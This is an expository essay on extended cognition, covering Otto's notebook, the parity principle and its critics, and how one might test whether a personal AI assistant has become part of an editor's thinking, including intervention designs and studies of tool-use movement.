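# How to tell whether an external system is part of a person's cognition or a tool they use

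## The question: when is something outside the head part of thinking?

Extended cognition is the view that things outside the brain and body are sometimes part of the processes by which a person remembers, reasons, recognizes things and decides. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) gives the examples of smartphones, pencil and paper, and a spouse who remembers appointments for their partner. Opponents reply that such things help people think but are not part of their thinking. The current debate began with Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998), and later authors still argue over that paper's examples.

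### Otto and Inga

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

Few would deny that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds even when not thinking about it, such as the belief that Paris is in France. A belief that someone is consciously thinking is an occurrent belief. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also had a standing belief about the address before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. The address is available when he needs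 it, and he acts on it automatically (they list four such features of the notebook). Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he walks.

Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook until he reads it there. They argue that he uses the notebook so constantly that this view would add the same extra step to explanations of countless things he does, whereas nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but walks to 51st Street because he once wrote that address in his notebook by mistake. Since only the notebooks differ, they conclude that the two men's beliefs differ because of something outside the head.

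Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, breaks the argument into steps, which makes it easier to see where a critic can object. The first premise is that the records in the notebook play the same part in explaining Otto's behavior as standing beliefs in his brain would. The second is that standing beliefs in his brain are mental states. The third is that anything that plays the same explanatory part as a person's mental state is itself a mental state of that person. The conclusion is that the records are mental states of Otto's.

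Gertler agrees that this follows, but rejects the claim that standing beliefs are mental states in the full sense, holding that only occurrent states are. She also disputes the lesson of Twin Otto. She argues that once each man has read his notebook, one is thinking "53rd" and the other "51st", and this difference inside their heads is enough to explain why they walk to different streets. That seems right about the walks, but the same reasoning applies to Inga, whose stored memory also guides her only through what she consciously recalls. Gertler accepts this consequence, though anyone who thinks that a sleeping person still has beliefs will find it hard to believe.

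The argument also depends on functionalism. Wheeler's *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010) defines this as the view that a state counts as a mental state of a certain type because of the role it plays, whatever its internal makeup. Similarly, a spring-driven clock and a quartz clock are both clocks because they keep time. If beliefs are like clocks in this way, ink on paper could in principle do a job that neurons usually do. A reader who thinks that belief requires living brain tissue, or consciousness, has no reason to accept the conclusion about Otto.

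### Tetris and the parity principle

Otto's belief is a state that can last for years, whereas a cognitive process, such as adding up a bill, is something that happens. Before they came to Otto, Clark and Chalmers argued that cognitive processes can extend beyond the body, and they warned that this would not settle whether beliefs can too. A calculation might run partly on paper while all of the person's beliefs stay in the brain.

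In its argument about processes, "The Extended Mind" compares three people who look at shapes on a screen and judge whether each would fit into a socket. The first has to rotate the shapes mentally. The second can do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, can use either ordinary mental rotation or a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

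In Tetris, a video game in which the player steers falling shapes into gaps, a player can rotate a shape by pressing a button or can imagine it rotated. Clark and Chalmers cite timings that the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated in 1994. A quarter turn with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including about 200 to select the button. Imagining the same turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds.

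Speed alone would only show that the button is a good tool. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to position it for a slot. They called such moves epistemic actions, meaning actions that change the world to make a mental task easier. Someone who pours cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, wants the physical change for its own sake.

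Clark and Chalmers argue that the implant's rotations are surely as cognitive as rotations in imagination. Using the button has the same computational structure as using the implant, but spread over player and computer. The remaining difference is that the implant is inside the skull and the computer is outside it. A critic who says the computer's rotations aren't cognitive because they happen outside the skull assumes the point in dispute.

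From this they draw the parity principle: when part of the world does some work in a task, it is part of the cognitive process if we would readily call that work part of the process had it gone on in the head. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, an essay collection with the same title as the 1998 paper, explains that the principle counters the habit of judging a process by its location and brings functionalism into the argument. Philosophers have long disputed how alike the inner and outer processes have to be.

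### Part of a process, or an influence on it

Everyone in the debate accepts that notebooks and buttons affect what people think. They disagree about whether such objects also constitute thinking, meaning that they are part of the process itself. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, compare this to a nerve releasing a chemical signal that makes a muscle contract. The release causes the contraction but is not part of it. They accuse defenders of extended cognition of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is holding it.

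In a later paper, *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that the critics have mistaken the argument, which relies on the parity principle and does not infer constitution from coupling. This is a fair defense of the Tetris argument. But the 1998 paper also observes that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, just as losing part of the brain would, and such a drop shows only that the person depended on the component. Menary concedes the point with the example of a diary. Without it he could not remember all his engagements, but it would be a mistake to infer from this alone that the diary is part of his memory.

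Wilson (2013) describes proponents of embedded cognition, the rival to extended cognition, as allowing that things outside the person can have a deep causal influence on cognition but placing cognition itself solely within the head. Rupert, a critic of extended cognition, defines it in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) as the claim that human cognitive states literally contain elements of the environment, as wholes contain their parts.

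Wheeler writes in *Breaking the Waves* that if extended cognition is true, a phone that stores numbers is sometimes literally part of its owner's memory. On the embedded view, the owner consults the phone, but the remembering happens in the brain. Both sides can agree on every call the owner makes and every number the owner could not produce without the phone. Wheeler defends extended cognition, but he grants that the embedded view has the better starting position, because cognitive science has long been successful in treating mental mechanisms as internal. A defender of extension therefore needs a finding or argument that the embedded view cannot easily accommodate.

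The skull matters less to this dispute than one might expect. Chalmers discusses Diva, an imaginary woman who loses the ability to divide through brain damage and regains it when doctors connect an external silicon circuit to her brain. Even Adams, Aizawa and Rupert accept that cases like hers would be extended cognition. Otto and the Tetris player, unlike Diva, use their devices through their senses and hands. Otto reads and writes, and the player watches the screen and presses a button.

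Chalmers thinks the strongest objection to extended cognition starts from this difference. If the mind consists of what goes on between perception and action, then anything a person has to look at or handle lies outside it. He does not think the objection is decisive, because Otto's notebook entry explains his walk in much the way that Inga's memory explains hers, even though Otto has to read the entry. But he acknowledges that this reply gives up a boundary many people find natural.

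### Offloading and ordinary tool use

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) mentions sticky notes, diary entries and shopping lists, and observes that brains are poor at storing large amounts of separate information for long periods. People also offload when they sketch, because new forms are hard to see in a mental image and much easier to see on paper.

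Most tool use, including most offloading, raises no question about the bounds of the mind. A shopper writes a list, reads it in the store and throws it away. The embedded account covers such cases, and we would understand the shopper no better by saying that the list was briefly part of their mind. Clocks, road signs and printed maps are simpler still, because in Heersmink's terms information flows one way, from the object to the reader, who has no influence on what it contains. Even Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had looked up the museum once in a guidebook.

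Calling something offloading doesn't settle whether it is part of thinking, though, since Otto offloads too. His case is hard because he relies on the same notebook for almost everything, every day. Chalmers reports that the philosopher Ned Block likes to say the extended mind thesis was false when the paper was written in 1995 but has since become true with the arrival of smartphones. Chalmers doubts that the thesis should depend on the date. But whether a device is part of someone's cognition plausibly does depend on the device and how the person uses it, so we need conditions for deciding which devices count.

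### Three proposed conditions

Three conditions recur in the literature. Causal coupling requires that the person and the external system affect each other, which an experimenter can show by changing one and watching the other. Functional equivalence requires that the system play a role that an inner cognitive process plays or could play. Bidirectional adaptation requires that the person and the system each change over time to fit the other.

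*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, April 2026) sets out the three conditions together for AI systems that learn from their users. Zhao requires all three, so a system that fails any one of them remains a tool or an external model of the user. A thermostat and the temperature of a house, for example, affect each other, and arguably each adjusts to the other, but nobody supposes that the thermostat has taken over the homeowner's thinking about warmth. Zhao excludes it under functional equivalence, because it cannot cope with new kinds of situation and nothing inside it corresponds to the homeowner's preferences. Zhao also separates integration from offloading, in which a person delegates work to a resource that does not adapt to how that person thinks.

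Each condition has an older source. Clark and Chalmers described a "two-way interaction" that joins a person and an external thing into a coupled system, and functional equivalence comes from their parity principle. Mutual adjustment comes from work on cognitive integration, in which an external system counts as part of a person's cognition. Menary uses the term for cases in which inner and outer processes constrain each other over time and jointly govern what the person does. John Sutton, another philosopher of integration, stressed that the outer parts need not copy the inner ones and are often useful because they differ. Heersmink, drawing on Kim Sterelny, describes "entrenchment", in which a person and an object have each changed to fit the other closely.

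These authors were not all working toward a single checklist. Heersmink says he is not offering necessary and sufficient conditions, and treats integration as a matter of degree. Sutton's emphasis on difference is hard to reconcile with a demand for equivalence. Heersmink and Zhao disagree even about the original example, Otto's notebook. Heersmink considers it a clear case of entrenchment, since Otto has filled it to suit his needs and built his routines around it. Zhao lists notebooks as mere storage and counts them, like spell-checkers, as tools. Zhao requires a system that itself learns how its user decides, and a notebook changes only when its owner writes in it.

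### What a verdict could change

A psychologist who accepts extended cognition has reason to study Otto and his notebook as one memory system, which includes the rules for writing things down and looking them up. A psychologist who holds the embedded view would study Otto's brain and treat the notebook as one of its inputs. Rupert argues against extended cognition, but he agrees in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that accepting it would change research and theorizing in cognitive science.

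The answer also affects how much credit people get for what they know. We ordinarily give people more credit for what they remember or work out than for what they can look up. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, report a worry among epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, that if external processes count as a person's own, people will know an implausible amount. A student might then know every battle date stored on their well-organized phone before reading any of the dates.

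The moral consequences are more speculative. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally in the same way as interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook holds his beliefs, burning it is closer to injuring him than to destroying his property. It is not clear that most people would agree. Wheeler imagines that Darwin is alive today and that creationists steal the notebook in which he sketched the tree of life. He writes that people might be appalled or delighted, but they would not wonder where part of Darwin's mind had gone.

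## First step: say what is being tested

Before testing whether a device is part of someone's cognition, a tester has to decide which of the person's capacities is in question, whether the claim is about a process or a lasting state, what period the test covers, and what to compare the results with. Any of these choices can determine the conclusion before anyone collects data.

In an invented case, Ana is an editor who accepts or declines submissions to a magazine. For six months, her personal AI assistant has stored her decisions and recommended a decision on each new submission. Ana sees the recommendation before she decides. Has the assistant become part of her cognition?

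### Which capacity

The case for extended cognition looks hopeless if the capacity being tested is as broad as "memory". Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, point out that human memory follows regularities. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. They doubt that similar regularities hold across people who use photo albums, address books, databases and strings around their fingers, and they conclude that there will be no science of extended memory. They are probably right about such a mixed collection. But Otto remembering addresses with his notebook is a single arrangement, and a psychologist could study how quickly he finds an entry and which entries he overlooks.

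Too narrow a description biases the test the other way. If the capacity is "deciding with the assistant's advice", the assistant takes part by definition. The tester should therefore describe the capacity without mentioning the device. In Ana's case, the capacity is judging submissions. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, also distinguishes a capacity, such as spatial memory, from the behavior that shows it, such as a mouse finding its way through a maze.

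The assistant's results on kinds of submission Ana has met before need to be kept separate from its results on kinds that are new to her. With familiar kinds, the assistant might do well by finding a similar case and repeating what she decided. Adams and Aizawa describe a program that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, and they deny that such a program is a cognitive mechanism. With a new kind of submission, there is no earlier decision to look up. Suppose the assistant agrees with Ana on 90 of 100 familiar submissions but on only 5 of 10 new ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. Someone who saw only the combined figure, 95 out of 110 or about 86 percent, would miss the failure on new submissions.

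Testing one capacity at a time also favors the device. In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) argues that a mechanism belongs to a person's cognitive system if it works together with overlapping sets of other mechanisms to produce many forms of intelligent behavior. He measures how closely mechanisms work together by conditional probability, the chance that one contributes given that certain others do. When people steer around obstacles, the visual mechanism that detects edges almost always contributes if the one that infers shape from shading does, so that probability is close to 1. The probability that the shape-from-shading mechanism contributes given that a certain motor mechanism does may be lower, because people can also cross a familiar room in the dark.

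Rupert ranks these probabilities for every group of mechanisms and every form of behavior, and looks for a gap between the high values and the low ones. The cognitive system consists of the mechanisms that appear most often above the gap. Four mechanisms and one form of behavior yield fifty probabilities, so nobody could do the full ranking for a real person, and Rupert means it as an account of what integration is. It still gives a rough idea of how the assistant would fare. The assistant contributes to one part of Ana's working life, whereas her eyesight contributes to nearly everything she does. A good result on judging submissions would therefore support a claim about that capacity, not about Ana's cognitive system as a whole.

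### Process or standing state

Akagi (2009) complains that people often overlook Clark and Chalmers's warning that showing that cognitive processes extend does not show that beliefs do. The philosopher Mark Sprevak, for example, argued that the reasoning behind extended cognition implies that anyone in a library believes the contents of its books. He took this absurd result to refute extended cognition. Akagi replies that Sprevak has confused the claim about processes with the claim about beliefs, since a person can accept that processes extend without accepting that library visitors believe what is in the books.

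Process claims and state claims require different evidence. Suppose that on Tuesday Ana is weighing whether to accept a short story while the assistant searches her past decisions. The process claim is that this search is part of her weighing. Suppose also that months ago she decided to decline stories narrated by animals. She has since forgotten this policy, but the assistant has it on record. The state claim is that on Sunday, when the assistant is off, she still believes this is her policy.

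If an experimenter altered the recommendations on Tuesday and Ana's decisions changed with them, that would bear on the process claim. It would not show what Ana believes on Sunday, because a critic could accept the result and still say that on Sunday she has no such belief, only a device that could remind her. To support the state claim, the tester would have to show that the stored policy guides Ana's plans and actions as a belief does, including when she isn't looking at it. Even that would not show that the assistant is part of her mind without an extra premise, which Gertler states, that anything containing some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.

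The process claim is easier to test because the tester can watch the process happen. But it matters less, because most of the consequences people care about depend on states, such as whether a student knows the dates stored on a phone or whether burning Otto's notebook injures him. It makes sense for Ana to start with the claim about the process of judging, as long as nobody later reports the result as a finding about her beliefs.

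### Over what period

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real cognitive resources are portable. A person can leave a calculator at home but takes their brain everywhere. They answer that a resource need only be generally available when the person needs it, since the brain also loses capacities temporarily during sleep, drunkenness and strong emotion. Their standard for processes is looser. If people could one day plug a module for extra short-term memory into their brains, the processes using it would be cognitive for as long as it was plugged in. By that standard, an afternoon with the assistant could be long enough for the processes that use it to count as cognitive.

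Rupert would want a much longer period. He argues that successful models in cognitive science distinguish a lasting architecture from the temporary things that help it produce behavior on a given occasion, and he reserves the term "cognitive system" for the architecture. Rupert reports that Andy Clark lets the system grow and shrink as the person picks up and discards resources. Ana's assistant is present throughout a test that covers one afternoon, but her six months with it are only a small part of a test that covers a thirty-year career.

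Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, suggests taking the timescale from the science that studies the capacity. For most claims about extended cognition, that is the scale on which organisms behave and develop. For judging submissions, the last few weeks of the six months seem about right, because by then the assistant has had time to learn and Ana has had time to get used to it. The verdict then holds only for those weeks, and a tester who wants to know how the two adapted to each other needs records from the beginning.

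### Compared with what

The obvious comparison is between Ana's decisions with and without the assistant. If they are slower or less consistent without it, she depends on it, but only in the way that Menary depends on his diary. Defenders of embedded cognition would expect the same result.

It is also unclear whether to test Ana without the assistant now or use her record from before she had it. After six months with the assistant, she may be out of practice at deciding alone, which would exaggerate what it adds. Her earlier record avoids that problem, but she had read fewer submissions then.

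A stricter comparison gives Ana an equivalent tool, such as the same assistant loaded with another editor's decisions. If she judges just as well with that one, her own assistant's record of her past decisions adds little to her judgment. Zhao requires a similar comparison across users. Changing the AI's state must affect this user's thinking differently from other users', because the system has learned how this particular user thinks. A search engine shapes how people look for information, but Zhao thinks it does not qualify because its effect is generic.

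This comparison also decides some cases in advance. A Tetris button does the same thing for every player, so insisting on personal influence rules out the debate's founding example of an extended process. A pocket calculator would fail too, although Clark and Chalmers count a calculator that is always at hand among a person's basic cognitive resources. In Ana's case it makes sense to run both comparisons and report them separately. The comparison with Ana alone would show how much she depends on having an assistant, and the comparison with the other editor's version would show how much depends on having this particular one.

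### Whether the tester needs a definition of cognition

Adams and Aizawa think all this leaves out the main thing, the "mark of the cognitive", meaning the features that separate cognitive processes from others. They accept the parity principle, at least in the sense that being inside the skull is not what makes a process cognitive. But they say we must first find the mark and then see which processes have it. They propose two necessary conditions for a process to be cognitive.

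One of Adams and Aizawa's claims is that cognitive processes involve non-derived content, which is meaning that no one has assigned. The word "museum" has derived content because its meaning comes from the conventions of English speakers, whereas no convention makes a state of Inga's brain a thought about a museum. Adams and Aizawa support the claim with a regress argument. If Mike's thoughts had meaning only because Ike interpreted them, Ike's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on, so some states must have meaning without being interpreted.

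The other condition is that the processes be of the kinds that psychology finds in brains. Adams and Aizawa argue that sciences mature by grouping things by their underlying causes. Francis Bacon looked for the common nature of hot things, including sunlight, damp hay and rubbed objects, but quite different processes turned out to make them hot. Similarly, Otto and Inga both arrive at 53rd Street, but Otto turns pages and reads, which Inga does not do when she remembers. His notes also have only derived content. The shapes on a Tetris screen are the blocks themselves, so they do not represent blocks at all.

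Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could extend beyond the body, much as some spiders begin digesting their prey outside their own bodies by injecting enzymes into it, but they hold that in fact it doesn't. Their definition is hard to apply, however. They admit that they cannot fully state the mark of the cognitive and that cognitive science knows relatively little about cognitive mechanisms. They also leave open whether every element of a cognitive process must have non-derived content, since the brain's own code might include items that work like punctuation marks. If some elements don't need it, the derived content of Otto's notes is not enough to exclude the notes from his cognition.

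The assistant is harder to classify than a notebook. The stored word "declined" clearly has derived content. But on Fred Dretske's theory, one of the theories of non-derived content that Adams and Aizawa mention, a state means whatever it has the function of indicating within its system. An internal state that training has shaped to track Ana's taste might therefore have non-derived content. It probably would not on John Searle's theory, which ties content to the causal properties of things like brains.

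Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, offers a rival definition. A process is cognitive if it meets four conditions:

- It manipulates or transforms structures that carry information.
- Its proper function, or what it is there to do, is to make information available that was not available before, either to the subject or to later processing.
- It does this by producing a representational state, with non-derived content, in the subject.
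- It belongs to that subject.

Rowlands draws the first three conditions from David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain turns the image on the retina into increasingly rich representations. He chose a theory about processes inside the head so that critics could not accuse him of favoring extension. He then applies the conditions to a Peruvian official who kept records in knotted cords. When the official ties and reads the knots, he manipulates structures that carry information. This produces perceptions and beliefs in him, which make facts he would otherwise have forgotten available to him again. Adams and Aizawa would look for non-derived content in the knots, but Rowlands requires it only in the person who reads them.

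But the workings of a telescope or a calculator also meet the first three conditions, so Rowlands uses the fourth, ownership, to exclude them. If surgeons routed a patient's gut through an external device, he argues, the digestion would still be the patient's, because it would break down the patient's food and supply the patient's energy. He thinks ownership of a cognitive process likewise depends on how it fits into the person's psychological life, but he doesn't work out what the right fit is. He replies, fairly, that his opponents must explain ownership too. That doesn't help someone testing Ana's assistant, because asking whether its work belongs to Ana is very close to the original question. Rowlands also offers his conditions only as sufficient, so a process that fails them might still be cognitive.

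Kaplan complains that the definitions in this debate rest on assumptions the other side has no reason to grant. Adams and Aizawa rely on non-derived content, for which no theory is generally accepted. The parity principle relies on functionalism and on a choice of grain, the level of detail at which to compare inner and outer processes. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* similarly argues that an internalist can propose a parity principle too, and that choosing between the two would require deciding beforehand whether the mind extends.

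Kaplan avoids defining cognition. Krickel describes the strategy as starting from activities that everyone accepts as cognitive, such as solving a math problem or learning the piano, and asking what makes them up. Clark likewise writes that "there is no need for a mark of the cognitive" because people already recognize the relevant patterns of behavior (quoted in Keijzer 2020, *Demarcating cognition*). Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, adds that a precise definition that favors one side hinders collaboration across theories and disciplines, which is part of what researchers use the concept for.

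Keijzer thinks intuition is an unstable starting point. People readily credit simple moving objects with minds, yet many find it absurd to call a slime mold cognitive, though it can find its way through a maze. This is a serious problem for a general theory of cognition, but less so for Ana, because hardly anyone would deny that judging submissions is cognitive. Krickel raises a problem that does affect Ana's case. Walking is part of the cognitive task of finding the way out of a maze, but nobody thinks this makes legs part of cognition in any interesting sense.

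So a tester who starts from agreed examples can show at most that the assistant takes part in Ana's judging. Adams and Aizawa could accept that and still deny that what the assistant does is cognitive. They allow that a gardener and her lopping shears might count as a single system for cutting branches, but say that the muscular processes in her arms do not extend into the shears.

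## Causal coupling: showing that person and system affect each other

Causal coupling is the easiest of the three conditions to test, because an experimenter can change either the person or the system and observe the effect on the other. Critics of extended cognition argue that a device can meet this condition without being part of anyone's thinking, just as a gardener and her shears affect each other even though the shears contain no muscle.

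### Coupled systems

Clark and Chalmers describe coupled systems in which every component plays an active causal role and the components jointly govern behavior as cognition usually does. Competence drops when the external component is removed, but this shows only dependence, so their argument has to rest on the two-way interaction and the joint control.

Clark and Chalmers's Scrabble example shows influence in both directions. A player shuffles the tiles on the rack, the new arrangement suggests part of a word, and this prompts another shuffle. The word the player finally chooses depends on the tiles and the player together. Clark and Chalmers admit that one could describe this as inner thinking plus a long series of actions and inputs, but they find that description needlessly complex, since nobody would describe the same shuffling that way if it happened in the head.

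In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers contrast their view with an older one from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. On the older view, two people who are alike inside can mean different things by "water" if the liquid around them has always differed chemically. But this difference lies in their past, and the two people still behave identically. In a coupled system, changing the external part while keeping the inner part the same may completely change what the person does, and an experiment can check whether it does.

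### Correlation and intervention

Agreement alone doesn't show that a person or a system affects the other. Suppose Ana and her assistant agree on 90 of 100 submissions. They might agree just as often if the assistant saved its recommendations in a file she never opened, because it has learned her taste and both are responding to the same stories.

Zhao requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the AI's state made by an experimenter:

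*P*(*H*ₜ₊₁ | do(*A*ₜ := *a*′)) ≠ *P*(*H*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A*ₜ is the state of the AI now, and *H*ₜ₊₁ is what the person thinks or does next. The expression do(*A*ₜ := *a*′) means the experimenter puts the AI into state *a*′, whatever state it would otherwise have been in. In words, forcing the AI into a chosen state changes the probabilities of what the person thinks or does next.

The "do" matters because a recommendation to accept is ordinarily a sign that the story suits Ana, so she is more likely to accept it even if she never sees the recommendation. If a coin toss decides what the assistant recommends, the recommendation no longer indicates whether the story suits her. If she still accepts more often when the assistant recommends accepting, the recommendation itself must be influencing her.

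Zhao also lists three observable signs of an integrated system: the states of the person and the AI change together, they respond to new inputs in a coordinated way, and performance falls when someone separates them. The unopened file could produce the first two signs without influencing Ana, and the third is the same drop in competence discussed earlier. The intervention is better evidence than any of these signs.

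Zhao's formula covers only the AI's effect on the person, however. For the interaction to be two-way, the reverse must also hold:

*P*(*A*ₜ₊₁ | do(*H*ₜ := *h*′)) ≠ *P*(*A*ₜ₊₁)

This half is simple to test with software. An experimenter could make two copies of the assistant, enter opposite decisions into them, and compare what they recommend for the next submission. Otto's notebook would pass as well, because what he reads in it depends on what he wrote. A road sign would fail. (Zhao deals with the person's effect on the AI under bidirectional adaptation, where the question is about lasting change.)

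### Is the influence specific to Ana?

Suppose Ana agrees to a trial with 200 submissions. All of them are borderline, because random recommendations on obviously good or bad stories would soon make her suspicious. The experimenter randomly assigns "accept" to 100 submissions and "decline" to the other 100. The assistant supports each recommendation with reasons drawn from Ana's past decisions.

Ana accepts 62 of the 100 submissions marked "accept" and 38 of the 100 marked "decline", an effect of 24 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a result would typically vary by chance, is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100), or about 7 points. The effect is more than three times that size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If neither recommendation changed Ana's chance of accepting a story, the two rates would differ only by chance, so the assistant satisfies Zhao's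 formula.

But almost any stimulus would satisfy it. A fire alarm, a cup of coffee and a stranger's note saying "decline this one" all change what Ana thinks next. Zhao therefore also requires the influence to differ between users, reflecting what the AI has learned about each.

To test whether the memory in Ana's own assistant adds to its influence, the experimenter repeats the trial with 200 more submissions and another editor's memory loaded, so that the reasons come from his decisions. Ana now accepts 60 of 100 submissions after "accept" and 40 of 100 after "decline", an effect of 20 points. The effect with her own assistant was 4 points larger, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points smaller to 23 points larger with her own assistant than with the other editor's memory. The trial shows that recommendations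 influence Ana, but not whether her own assistant's memory adds to that influence.

Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 2,400 submissions in each of the four groups, or 9,600 in all. At 20 a day, Ana would need 480 working days, and both she and the assistant might change in that time. Even then, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Forty-eight editors could judge 200 submissions each instead, but the result would describe editors on average, not Ana.

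Zhao compares different users, whereas this trial compares two memories with the same user. If the experimenter compared only users, Ana might stand out because she is easily swayed. A better trial would have both editors work with both memories. The influence would be personal if each editor responded more strongly to the assistant that had learned from that editor.

This stricter test still wouldn't distinguish a system that helps Ana think from one that is good at persuading her. An advertiser who has studied her habits might influence her more than anyone else, but nobody would call the advertisement part of her cognition. Zhao has to rely on the other two conditions to exclude the advertisement.

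### How much interaction is enough

Some philosophers look at how intense the interaction is. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who writes with Aizawa) and Maher draw one such test from the complex-systems researcher Herbert Simon and the philosopher John Haugeland. Parts of the same component interact intensely, or at "high bandwidth", while separate components exchange only simplified results. For example, a philosophy department with offices all over a campus is still one department because its members meet and argue about whom to hire. They then send the dean's office only a short report.

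Haugeland applied the test to finding his way from Berkeley to San Jose. He picks the right road, stays on it, and gets off at the end. Someone could instead memorize every step and turn, and we would count that memory as part of the intelligence that got them there. Haugeland argues that because he responds to the road all the way, it serves the same function and is therefore part of the system that finds San Jose.

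The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins proposed a related test, quoted by Rupert, that places the boundary of a cognitive system at a "steep gradient" in the density of interactions that transform representations. Hutchins concluded that a naval crew and many of its instruments sometimes form a single cognitive system. An advantage of his test is that it doesn't require a fixed amount of interaction, only a place where the amount falls sharply.

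Ana's assistant does badly on both tests. It sends her a recommendation and a few reasons, and she sends back one word, which is more like the report to the dean than the argument in the department. Otto's notebook seems to do badly too. Adams and Maher count it as high-bandwidth because Otto always carries it, can easily open it, trusts what it says, and wrote in it only things he had endorsed. These facts make the notebook available and trusted, but it still gives him only a few words when he looks up an address.

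The tests also produce false positives. Brain activity alters the local flow of blood within seconds, and thinking soon stops if the flow does. Yet few would say that blood is part of a calculation. It is a background condition, which a process needs but does not include. Adams and Maher give the example of Nat, who jumps from a platform on a bungee cord. Nobody could explain the motion of his body or the cord without taking the other into account, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord.

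Hutchins can exclude blood and bungee cords because they do not transform representations. But the software that turns stored text into letters on Ana's screen transforms far more representations than her assistant does, and it is as much a background condition as the light in the room. Opponents in a fast game of online chess also exchange representations constantly, though neither is part of the other's mind. Adams and Maher conclude that tight coupling is not enough, and that the whole system must also work with meanings and take responsibility for them, which involves a kind of self-criticism.

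### Statistical signs of a single system

A few psychologists have looked for evidence in how people move their tools. *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) starts from an observation by the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter who is hammering smoothly attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer, but starts to notice it if it is too heavy or the nails bend. Dotov and his coauthors reasoned that a working tool is part of the system doing the task, and that a malfunction should temporarily remove it from that system.

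While counting backwards by threes, six students used a mouse to steer a dot that kept moving away from the pointer. Each did six one-minute trials. For three seconds about halfway through each trial, the pointer still roughly followed the mouse, but random jumps made it hard to control.

The researchers analyzed the sideways acceleration of the hand. They computed a running total of the values, cut it into windows of *n* measurements, and fitted a straight line in each window. *F*(*n*) is the typical distance between the running total and these lines. It grows roughly as *n* to the power α. If α is 0.5, the movements are white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the ones before it. If α is 1, they are pink noise, also called 1/*f* noise, in which the influence of earlier values fades very slowly.

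Dotov and his coauthors took pink noise as a sign of an "interaction-dominant" system, whose parts continually alter one another's behavior. In a "component-dominant" system, separate parts do fixed jobs and pass on the results. They expected pink-type noise while the mouse worked and white noise while it didn't. The exponent fell during the malfunction, though not quite to the level of white noise, and recovered afterwards. In a second experiment, they analyzed nine of the thirteen participants. People also counted more slowly during the malfunction, which suggests that the mouse was taking up their attention.

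The same team soon conceded that component-dominant systems can also produce pink noise. In *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011) therefore reanalyzed the six students' movements. They measured how much the exponent varies between small and large fluctuations, because they considered wide variation harder to explain without interaction. The average spread was 0.236 before the malfunction, 0.202 during it and 0.199 after it.

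The fall in the spread was statistically significant, but the spread did not recover once the mouse was working again, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that the malfunction was taxing enough to have a lasting effect, although they found no change from trial to trial that would point to general fatigue. If a narrower spread means that the mouse has left the system, then the mouse remained outside the system after the malfunction ended, whereas the original exponent and the counting suggest that it had returned. The later paper *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017) reports a replication and again finds signs of weaker integration during the malfunction.

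The change in the noise also has a simpler explanation. The experimenters made the pointer jump at random, and a hand trying to follow it will probably move more randomly too, whether or not the mouse had been part of the person's cognition.

Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand make a related criticism in *Bee-ing In the World*, arguing that people with a faulty mouse are trying to fix it or find out what is wrong, so the interaction has changed but not broken down. In their own experiment, ten students wore virtual-reality headsets and tracked a virtual bee, first by sight and sound, then by sound alone, and then with no cue to its location. The exponent for their tracking errors rose from 0.33 to 0.52 to 0.68, and fell again as the cues returned. No tool had failed, so a shift in such an exponent need not mean that a tool is no longer part of a system.

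In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) asked whether people with tools form extended cognitive systems. Participants stood in front of a gap 40 to 75 centimeters wide and judged whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. They either looked at the gap or explored it blindfolded with a wooden rod or an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that vibrates more strongly the closer a surface is. Of 27 participants, 19 provided usable movement data. The average exponent for hand movements was 1.29 with the rod and 1.27 with the torch, between pink noise and the 1.5 of brown noise, in which each position is a random step from the last.

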